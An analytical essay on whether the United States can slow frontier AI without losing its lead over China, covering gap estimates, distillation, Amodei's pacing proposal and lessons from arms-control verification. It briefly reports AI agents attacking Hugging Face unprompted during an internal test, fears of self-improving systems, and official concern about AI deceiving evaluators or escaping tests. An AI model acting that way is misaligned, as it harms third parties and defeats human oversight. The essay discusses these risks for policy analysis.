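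The word of a speaker with a stake in the outcome is weak evidence, because he would probably say the same thing whether or not it was true. Suppose we think there is an even chance that a proposed rule would make the United States lose its lead, and that a lobbyist would say so in 95 per cent of cases where it was true and 90 per cent where it was false. His claim should raise our estimate only from 50 to about 51 per cent. If an independent expert would say so in 80 per cent of the true cases and 20 per cent of the false ones, her claim should raise it from 50 to 80 per cent.

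Even if we ignore the lobbyist completely, we still have the 50 per cent we began with. His interest gives us no reason to think the claim is false. Some people have also supported a competitor argument with nothing to gain from it. Sakharov, for example, had no stake in the American weapons budget, but he agreed with the Joint Chiefs of Staff about Stalin.

A speaker's interests matter most when the audience cannot check what he says. Anyone can see whether a Chinese company has released a model as good as the best American one, but an AI developer may be the only one who knows how long a new testing requirement would delay its next model, and it has an obvious reason to exaggerate the delay.

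People who want to slow AI have interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei sincerely wants to slow AI, but says all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. In Karpf's view, Anthropic is winning the race and wants the government to make its competitors do the testing and auditing it already does. Non-profits that work to prevent an AI catastrophe also depend on donors who think one is reasonably likely. In her note on the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter, Leach refers readers to a Politico report on a $665 million cryptocurrency fund.

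Karpf makes a stronger point about money when he discusses the embedded evaluators that Amodei's plan relies on. If they earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, Karpf says, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much, the money will have to come from people who have invested heavily in the company. This would be a problem even if someone with no stake in AI had proposed the plan.

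Abiri quotes Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In 2026 Amodei asked the industry to slow down. The two positions are compatible, because he now wants companies to slow down together and hopes to bring in China. Abiri treats the 2023 statement as part of the industry's strategic use of national security, while Karpf sees a commercial advantage in the 2026 request. They could both be right, since speed helps a company that is catching up, and a common limit may help one that is ahead. But if self-interest can explain both positions, we can't use it to decide which one to accept.

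## Slowing AI and the fear of losing to China

In 2023, Amodei warned Congress that a pause would hand power to America's adversaries, a common objection to the open letter of that March. People who have proposed slowing AI since then have usually met the same objection, and some of them, including Amodei, now partly accept it. Whether the objection is right depends largely on how far behind China is and on what would happen to Chinese AI if American companies slowed down.

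### From a pause to "pacing"

The signers of the 2023 letter wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not quickly agree to a pause, but no leading laboratory paused. Critics soon brought up China, which the letter had not mentioned. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said the month after the letter came out that a six-month pause would simply benefit China.

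Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a different reason for having rejected a pause. He says it "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is about how people would have used the time, and it does not depend on competition with China.

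In 2025 the US government made winning the AI race its official policy. Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and the AI Action Plan was titled "Winning the Race". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes a later remark by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

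In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They feared that AI would improve faster than people could learn to control it, and they asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Center for American Progress, a think tank, notes that the employees did not say how to do this. The argument that competitors would go ahead anyway had less force against their proposal than against a purely American slowdown, because they wanted an international effort.

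Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave an especially alarming version of that argument in Washington on 8 September. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* also quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

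Amodei published his essay four days later and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and this had made progress much faster since the summer. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits on how fast companies in democracies could advance, and then an attempt to coordinate with China.

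House Speaker Mike Johnson answered on CNN the next day, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, and had written that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. Johnson added that it was fine if the companies wanted to slow down. This fits badly with his reason, because a voluntary slowdown would help China just as much as one required by Congress. He may have meant that a company can speed up again as soon as China gains on it, while a law takes longer to repeal.

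Trump said the same day that "who wins AI wins", and that people worried about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen". Someone who believes the second claim doesn't need the competitor argument, because he sees no danger to slow down for. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), when Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American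 leadership. By 10 November, however, Bessent was looking forward to exchanging testing methods for advanced models with China.

### Amodei's limit on slowing down

Amodei believes that AI must slow down, but that the United States cannot safely slow down by more than its lead. "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have", he wrote in September, in a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI. He thought that if US companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects without such limits would pull ahead.

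In his November essay, Amodei calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the same essay, he proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. These positions are consistent because a country that is ahead can slow down and still build AI first, as long as the delay is no longer than its lead.

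For the same reason, Amodei wants a lead "as large as possible". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that he and Trump agree on the need to keep China behind. Amodei is stricter in some ways. He wants the United States to sell China no advanced chips, while Trump has been open to selling it Nvidia's H200. It is odd to refuse a slowdown because every month counts and then offer a rival the chips it lacks, though Trump may hope the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers.

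Some Chinese commentators, including Qi, see little difference between the two sides of the American dispute. According to NDTV Profit, Victor Gao, of a Beijing think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and that this was why it was so committed to leading in AI itself. When Americans offer to cooperate on safety while demanding the largest possible lead, the offer can easily look to China like a Cold War tactic for holding it back. Gao does not speak for his government, but his reasoning illustrates the security dilemma, since he treats American efforts to stay ahead as a reason for China to catch up.

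### Is China in the same race?

Bessent's claim that there is no day after tomorrow makes sense only if a defeat would be permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. According to the doctrine, self-improving AI would turn even a small lead into a permanent one, and the leader could control its AI.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it a fiction that the United States and China are already racing to gain a permanent advantage through AI. He does not dismiss the dominance doctrine, though, and in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he accepts that AI may one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

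In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander describes a Chinese plan that some observers call "fast follow". China expects to take about ten years to catch up in chipmaking. Until then it accepts that its models will be somewhat worse, keeps the gap small by smuggling chips and copying American advances, and tries to win by using AI more widely in factories, robots and weapons. Alexander thinks Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, because otherwise they would not be so calm about America reaching it a year or two before them.

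On the other side, Amadori and colleagues cite the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, who said that AGI was now the company's primary objective. But some of this ambition began as imitation. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the founder of DeepSeek was considering nuclear fusion and air taxis, among other things, until OpenAI's release of ChatGPT convinced him that AGI was a good bet.

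China's goals matter because a country that plans to follow is less likely to rush past a leader that slows down. But the competitor argument can hold even if the two countries have different goals. A follower could pull ahead by accident, and Chinese leaders might change their plans if they saw a chance to lead. Alexander wrote in late 2025, before Chinese and American officials agreed to hold talks on superintelligence.

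### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single index of ability. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

This figure measures how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls it the backward-looking gap and contrasts it with the forward-looking gap, the time China will need to reach today's American level. Anyone deciding whether to slow down needs the forward-looking figure, but it is a forecast. If American companies took seven months to make that progress, Chinese companies with fewer chips might take ten. Because models are released at intervals, the gap also shrinks when a good Chinese model comes out and grows when the next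 American one does.

Several measures give a shorter gap. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models with published weights trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, put the gap between open and closed models at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But Mozilla's figures also show that the best open models small enough to run on a single server are considerably weaker.

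The smallest gap comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The best American model's advantage there fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent, War on the Rocks reports, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index. This is a difference in scores, so it doesn't show how many months ahead the American model is. It may also shrink simply because voters find it hard to tell two good answers apart. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that some people argue better test results do not mean China has solved its chip shortage.

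All these figures compare publicly available models. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate of the gap, because American companies often withhold their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The gap may also have grown during the autumn. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that the gap might reach nine months. On one widely used index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though a recent change to the index's tests had slightly disadvantaged the Chinese models.

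### Why the gap is not larger

A gap of seven months is surprisingly small given how few chips China has. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with more computing power in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.

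Other estimates of the advantage in computing power are lower. Alexander put it at 10 to 1 in 2025, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about 9 to 1. Even these ratios suggest a longer lead than tests show.

The Institute for Progress thinks Chinese companies recover about six and a half of the 13 months through distillation. Toner (2026) defined distillation for the Senate Judiciary Committee as prompting one AI model for outputs that can be used to train another. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its models, with more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. By September it had counted more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

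Distillation is only one way to learn from a leader. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind someone else. Chinese companies can buy training data more cheaply a few months after American ones have paid full price, and they can avoid methods the Americans have found don't work. Sometimes a follower only needs to see that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

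But it is uncertain how much China gains from distillation. The Institute for Progress relied partly on experiments in which DeepSeek used its own best model to train smaller ones. In one, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. This shows distillation can help a weak model a great deal, but a model already close to the best may gain much less.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives Chinese models a useful start but is far from the main cause of their progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looks at what the three companies used Anthropic's models for and judges the effect "very mixed".

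The chips imply that American companies lead by 13 months, but the tests show a lead of about seven. Copying could explain the difference of roughly six months, but so could clever methods that let Chinese companies get more from each chip. ChinaTalk doubts the second explanation, since companies with more chips can run more experiments and should find such methods sooner. The cause matters because if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy but would keep their own skill.

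In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic introduced new protections against distillation and said early evidence suggested they had cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation is worth six months, Chinese models should then have started to fall further behind, and by late November there were signs that they had. But the US government had also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in Asia, and at least one of those companies, Zhipu, reportedly delayed its models because it was short of chips. Nobody can yet say how much each cause contributed.

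### What an American slowdown would do

If China's progress did not depend on American models, the effect of a slowdown would be easy to work out. If China were seven months behind and American companies stopped completely, China would catch up in seven months and then go ahead.

The Institute for Progress's figures instead imply that China might spend several months near today's American level before passing it. Copying might still bring China roughly level after six or seven months, because the existing American models would still be there to learn from. To go further, it would have to rely more on its own chips, which alone would take about 13 months to reach today's American level. China would probably pass that level somewhat sooner than this suggests, because companies can use the models they have already copied to speed up their own research.

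Bessent made a similar point himself. El Financiero's *EU advierte que 'no habrá pasado mañana' si China toma delantera* (2026) reports that, in Dallas on the same day he ruled out a pause, he said Chinese companies could never overtake the United States because they distil its models. He compared them to a student who copies a classmate's homework and so can never get a higher mark. If he was right, China would not pull ahead during an American pause either. He could still say that China drawing level would be bad enough, but that is less frightening than the prospect he had described in Washington.

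Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to share Bessent's view of copying. He banned his AI lab from distilling other companies' models. One of his reasons, according to a Chinese news report cited by AI Under Heaven, was that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever produce something better.

Most proposals would not stop American companies completely. ChinaTalk considers two milder kinds of slowdown, one of which limits the inputs to development, such as computing power or the use of AI to do AI research.

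A limit on computing power would shorten the lead less than one might expect. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it provides a 13-month lead and each doubling contributes equally, each adds about three and a quarter months. If American companies could use only half their computing power to develop new models, they would lose only one of those doublings. The table shows the leads that would eventually result, in months. Copying might continue to erase half of the lead from computing power, or it might continue to erase about six and a half months, whatever the size of that lead.

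| Share of computing power that American companies may use for development | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if copying recovers half of it | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (16 to 1) | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half (8 to 1) | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| A quarter (4 to 1) | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because a company cannot distil a model before it comes out, so copying alone would always leave China a little behind. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that such limits would take away a good part of the US lead, but probably not all of it. If the true US advantage in computing power is 9 to 1, the United States has less of a lead to give up.

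The other kind of slowdown lets companies develop models as fast as before but makes them wait longer to release them. Suppose American companies now release a model two months after finishing it, and Chinese companies match it seven months after its release. China is then nine months behind what the Americans have in their laboratories. If the Americans hold each model for six more months, copying at the same speed would leave China 15 months behind. Using its own chips, China would do slightly better and be 13 months behind.

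The real gap would therefore grow from nine months to 13. But the gap between the models on sale would shrink from seven months to five, because the American ones would be eight months old. This could alarm Congress and send some customers to Chinese companies, although according to ChinaTalk, much of the lost American revenue might not go to China.

Delaying a model's release also improves safety less than it may appear to. It gives companies time to test the model before the public can misuse it, but it doesn't slow the improvement of models inside their laboratories. A later release date would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during an internal test.

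### What could use up the lead

These calculations assume that computing power will remain about as valuable as it has been. That may not be true if AI comes to do most AI research. Amodei's speed limits would then hold back American companies, while China could let its AI improve itself freely. China would still have to reach that stage, and it would have fewer chips when it did, but supporters of the dominance doctrine have good reason to worry about a limit that applies only to Americans.

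Parrack, who works at the research organisation Forethought, thinks the United States has room to slow down because its lead in chips is much more secure than its lead in models. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one. He thinks this makes the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast, because research does not speed up in proportion to computing power. The company could therefore match a Chinese company's pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

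Amodei also considers what would happen if China pooled its chips and the United States could not. By his figures, four equal Chinese companies working together would have slightly more computing power than one leading American company. Laws against collusion make it hard for American companies to do the same, and he says that some of the coordination he wants would need government help.

Theft could erase the American lead over China faster than any slowdown would. If Chinese spies copied the weights of the best American model, the gap would shrink to almost nothing overnight, however fast American companies had been moving. Parrack argues that this is a reason to slow down, because companies need time to secure their systems. The argument is persuasive if they spend the time on security, but otherwise a slower pace gives spies longer to steal a model that is still worth having.

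A slowdown could also push Chinese companies to do more research of their own. They already lead in some methods for making models more efficient, and AI Under Heaven argues that they would be more original if imitation were not so easy. Taking away the models they imitate might slow them for a year but make them stronger competitors afterwards. The protections against distillation that Anthropic wants could have the same effect, so anyone who fears it from a slowdown should also worry about those protections.

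The lead in chips depends on export controls, which limit what the United States and its allies sell to China. Tightening them is risky for the United States because China could respond by cutting off sales of rare earths, metals that are needed to make American missiles and drones. China controls most of the world's supply of these metals.

Going fast may gain the United States less than it seems to. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. If a steadier pace avoided some of these setbacks, the United States might lose little or no time. This is plausible but hard to measure, since nobody knows which setbacks a slower company would have avoided.

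### How large a lead would be enough?

In May 2026, before Amodei called for a slower pace, his company, Anthropic, argued in *2028* (2026) for getting further ahead of China. The paper says that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped chip smuggling, closed Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres, and prevented distillation. These measures would widen the lead mainly by slowing China, so they would not require American companies to go faster.

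Anthropic thinks a larger American lead over China would make AI safer, because a close race would discourage testing and regulation. It also doubts that Chinese companies are careful enough. Only three of China's 13 leading AI laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. In American government tests that used a common trick to bypass safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

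These are good reasons to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but it is less clear that a larger lead makes everyone safer. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a country somewhat behind its rival can be more reckless than one that is level. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh armies and industries.

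Amodei's plan requires a larger lead. He says that an extra year or two before AI reaches a critical level of ability could greatly reduce the danger. Suppose American companies would reach that level in January 2028, and China, nine months behind, in October. If the Americans took an extra year, they would get there three months after China, and if they took two, 15 months after. His limit therefore rules out the delay he wants unless China slows down too.

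China might slow down even without an agreement if it had less to copy. If it fell 13 months behind, it would reach the critical level in February 2029, just after the Americans if they delayed by one year, but before them if they delayed by two. A 24-month lead would be enough for either delay. But Anthropic hoped for such a lead by 2028, and Amodei fears that AI agents could do enormous damage by the autumn of 2027. If the Americans wait for that lead before slowing down, the danger could arrive first.

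Qian doubts that people who want a larger lead would ever decide it was large enough. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that stricter controls on chips and distillation would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked them, "How far ahead is far ahead?", nobody had a clear answer.

She thinks this is because the fear does not come from the measured gap. When tests show China is behind, people point to its other strengths, such as its engineers, electricity or data, which she argues matter much less than they seem to. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the chips to use it for AI. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any limit on speed.

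She is right to ask for a number, because without one nobody can tell when the condition has been met. But the lack of a single answer does not show that the fear is unreasonable, since the lead a country needs depends on how long it wants to slow down and how uncertain its estimates are. If the United States wanted a year for safety work and thought its estimate of the gap could be off by three months, it would need a lead of about 15 months. Anyone who says the United States must get further ahead before it slows down should be able to make a similar calculation, and to say what would change their mind once it had that lead.

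## "They would cheat": verification and conditional restraint

A country that slows down alone may lose its lead, but if its rival slows down too, the lead need not shrink. The competitor argument therefore counts against holding back alone, but not by itself against conditional restraint, the offer "we will if you will". If the rival refuses, we go on building and have lost only the time it took to ask. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues that a slowdown by one country doesn't work, then describes how two countries could check on each other.

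Anyone who also wants to rule out an offer of conditional restraint has to show that the rival would accept it and then cheat. Even a rival that would rather hold back, as in an assurance game, needs some way of knowing that we are holding back too.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The best evidence for the cheating objection is what the Soviet Union did after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made vaccines and other medicines as cover for developing weapons. By the late 1980s, Biopreparat and the army's own laboratories together employed perhaps 60,000 people. Their scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases, and tried to produce antibiotic-resistant strains. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of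 being ordered to start.

The convention did little to stop them. It has no inspectors, and a government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected the real cause but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible.

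The West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. When American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, their hosts still denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force.

Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe the American renunciation of 1969 and assumed the work had just become more secret. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons programme. According to the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, American intelligence had encouraged the mistake by passing false reports of secret weapons work through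 double agents.

Soviet biologists had also told their government that the new genetics could produce better weapons, so suspicion was not the only motive. But good inspections could have exposed the Soviet programme and shown Soviet leaders that there was no American one.

The breach probably did the United States less harm than its size suggests, because the Americans had already given up their germ weapons and were relying on nuclear ones to deter an attack. The cheating objection depends on the premise that keeping an agreement a rival breaks is worse than having no agreement. That premise is therefore doubtful even in this case, though it is much more plausible for a technology that could give the cheat a permanent advantage.

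### Missiles that inspectors could count

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

Each side first told the other how many missiles it had and where they were, and inspectors went to check. The inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed and could visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. Their hosts had nine hours to get them to a site once they had named it. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Both groups checked what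 came out of the gates. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one, so the Americans installed a machine that could X-ray the containers.

The INF Treaty's total ban made the inspectors' job easier because any remaining missile was a breach. If the treaty had allowed each side 200 missiles, finding one would not have shown a violation.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as scheduled. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, and later said the tests had begun around 2008. Russia denied this and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania violated the treaty. The United States withdrew in August 2019, partly because the treaty had never limited China.

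The inspectors' departure may have contributed to Russia's cheating, but Russia had also complained for years that its neighbours were allowed to build missiles that it was not. American intelligence discovered the breach without inspectors, but this took several years, and the Americans then spent several more trying to persuade Russia to comply. The delay was tolerable because a few dozen extra missiles could not disarm a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

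### Catching a cheat in time

The two treaties suggest that, in general, an agreement can hold if a breach is likely to be detected before it yields a decisive gain. Neither side has to trust the other, and inspectors don't have to find everything.

Suppose that cheating takes 12 months to give the cheater an advantage, and that inspectors check every three months, with a 40 per cent chance of detecting it each time. The chance that they miss it all four times is 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent, so they have about an 87 per cent chance of detecting it in time. If the cheater needs only three months, the inspectors get one check, and the chance falls to 40 per cent.

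This difference may determine whether the rival cheats. With an 87 per cent chance of detection, cheating is worthwhile only if the rival would gain more than about 6.7 times as much from succeeding as it would lose from being caught. With a 40 per cent chance, the gain only has to exceed two thirds of the loss.

The 87 per cent figure holds only if the checks are independent, and real ones may not be. Suppose there is a one in three chance that the rival has hidden its project where these inspectors never look, and that otherwise each check has a 60 per cent chance of finding it. A single check still has a 40 per cent chance of finding the project, but four together now find it only about 65 per cent of the time. Combining different methods, such as satellites, inspectors and informers, would be better than repeating the same one.

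We also need time to respond. If restarting our own programme would take three months, a discovery in the twelfth month is too late, and the three earlier checks together have a 78 per cent chance of catching a violation. Inspectors can accuse an honest rival too. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, four checks a year will produce at least one false accusation in about 19 per cent of years. An agreement therefore needs some way to investigate an alarm before either side acts on it.

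### What inspectors could check in AI

The most capable AI systems need a lot of equipment, which inspectors can look for. A data centre with 100,000 leading chips uses well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and nearly all of it becomes heat that a satellite can detect. The table lists what two countries could try to check.

| | Possible methods | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, a national registry, devices that report a chip's location | Smuggled chips, or chips a country makes in secret |
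| Data centres | Satellite and infrared images, power use, visits | Small sites, or a secret project inside an ordinary one |
| Large training runs | Power meters, repeating a sample of the computation | A run split between sites or disguised as other work |
| Company practice | Embedded evaluators, company records, whistleblowers | Work that the company keeps away from evaluators |
| Ideas and software | Spies and informers | Most new methods, small experiments and stolen weights |

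The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes several ways to check what chips are doing without exposing a company's secrets. Meters could record a data centre's power use, and the pattern could indicate whether it is training a model or serving customers. Secure parts built into the chips could confirm particular facts about their use. One country could rerun a small sample of the other's computations to check that they match what it declared. A trusted AI system could read confidential files, report only whether they showed a breach of the agreement, and then erase its memory.

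None of these methods is ready. IFP says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world are working on technical verification of AI. It thinks governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. This is awkward for people who want to control the pace of AI development without pausing it. It is easier to confirm that a data centre is switched off than that it is doing only permitted work, just as a total ban on missiles is easier to verify than a partial one.

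Many of the chips are also outside the United States and China. IFP reports the White House's claim that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips it rented in Thailand. An inspection agreement that covered only those two countries would miss projects like that.

Better software would make hiding easier. IFP says that the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability may be falling by a factor of at least ten a year. Suppose a dangerous system would need 100,000 chips today and inspectors can find any site with more than 5,000. At that rate, the project would need only 5,000 chips after about 16 months, and inspectors might miss it. Progress would probably slow during a pause, but researchers could keep looking for better methods with small experiments that outsiders would not notice.

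Even so, a country that has to hide its work can use only a small part of its computing power, which slows it down and gives inspectors more time. If a small data centre would need years to produce anything decisive, inspectors who reliably find every large one may protect an agreement quite well without finding the small ones.

### Building the tools first

IFP does not recommend slowing AI now, but it wants the government to prepare in case AI systems take over AI research and this proves dangerous. Much of its advice is about verification. It proposes a consortium of government, industry and charities, led partly by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The consortium would pay for research, build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify and lend out hardware for tests. A single rack of the latest equipment can cost more than $3 million, which few university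 laboratories can afford.

The most original proposal is a contest in which each team gets a small cluster of chips, signs mock agreements with the others about how to use it, and wins prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or proving that another team broke one. The results would help replace the invented 40 per cent in the detection example with a measured figure, at least for small clusters. They would be weaker evidence of whether a government could hide a large project with the help of its army and secret police.

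IFP also wants two federal agencies to fund research into verification. It cites Project Vela, in which the United States developed ways to detect secret Soviet nuclear tests. It wants intelligence agencies to track foreign computing power with satellites, informers and records of chip sales, because inspections are of little use if a rival has undeclared data centres.

### Evaluators inside the companies

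Satellites cannot show whether a company is letting one AI system design the next. Someone would have to see the company's records and talk to its staff, and Amodei proposed embedded evaluators for this purpose in September 2026. They would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

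In his November essay, Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment, but thezvi reports that the companies are not giving evaluators everything an employee would see, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators with partial access may still be useful, but they can't certify that nothing is going on in the areas they can't see.

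Amodei now wants Congress to make such checks compulsory, as one of five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test it, and according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could block its training, internal use or release. Companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the other two principles. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

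If an AI system could build its successor in 30 days, a 90-day wait would lengthen each generation to 120 days. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own new frontier models, with an exception for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Satellites could not detect a company breaking such a rule, so enforcement would depend on the evaluators.

So their independence would matter a great deal. Hot Air, which is hostile to Amodei, objects that money, friendship and marriage connect Anthropic to many of the organisations that might do the auditing. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that the plan depends on a regulator that nobody would check. These objections would be even more serious in an international agreement, because Beijing would have to trust the evaluators' findings about Anthropic,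 and Washington those of their counterparts about DeepSeek.

China has no such counterparts yet. In The Indian Express's *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service. But no independent outsider has a right to stay inside a laboratory while it develops a model. Official Chinese guidance now mentions AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape from tests, so the two governments share at least some concerns.

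The wording of an agreement also affects whether anyone can verify it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the White House Accord with the agreements that the American government negotiates over foreign investments. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies state what they "believe" each of them "should" do, so nobody can catch a company breaking its promise.

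### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to limit anything that inspectors could check. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one says "AI".

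The Greek site InfoCom notes in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. One likely case is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country.

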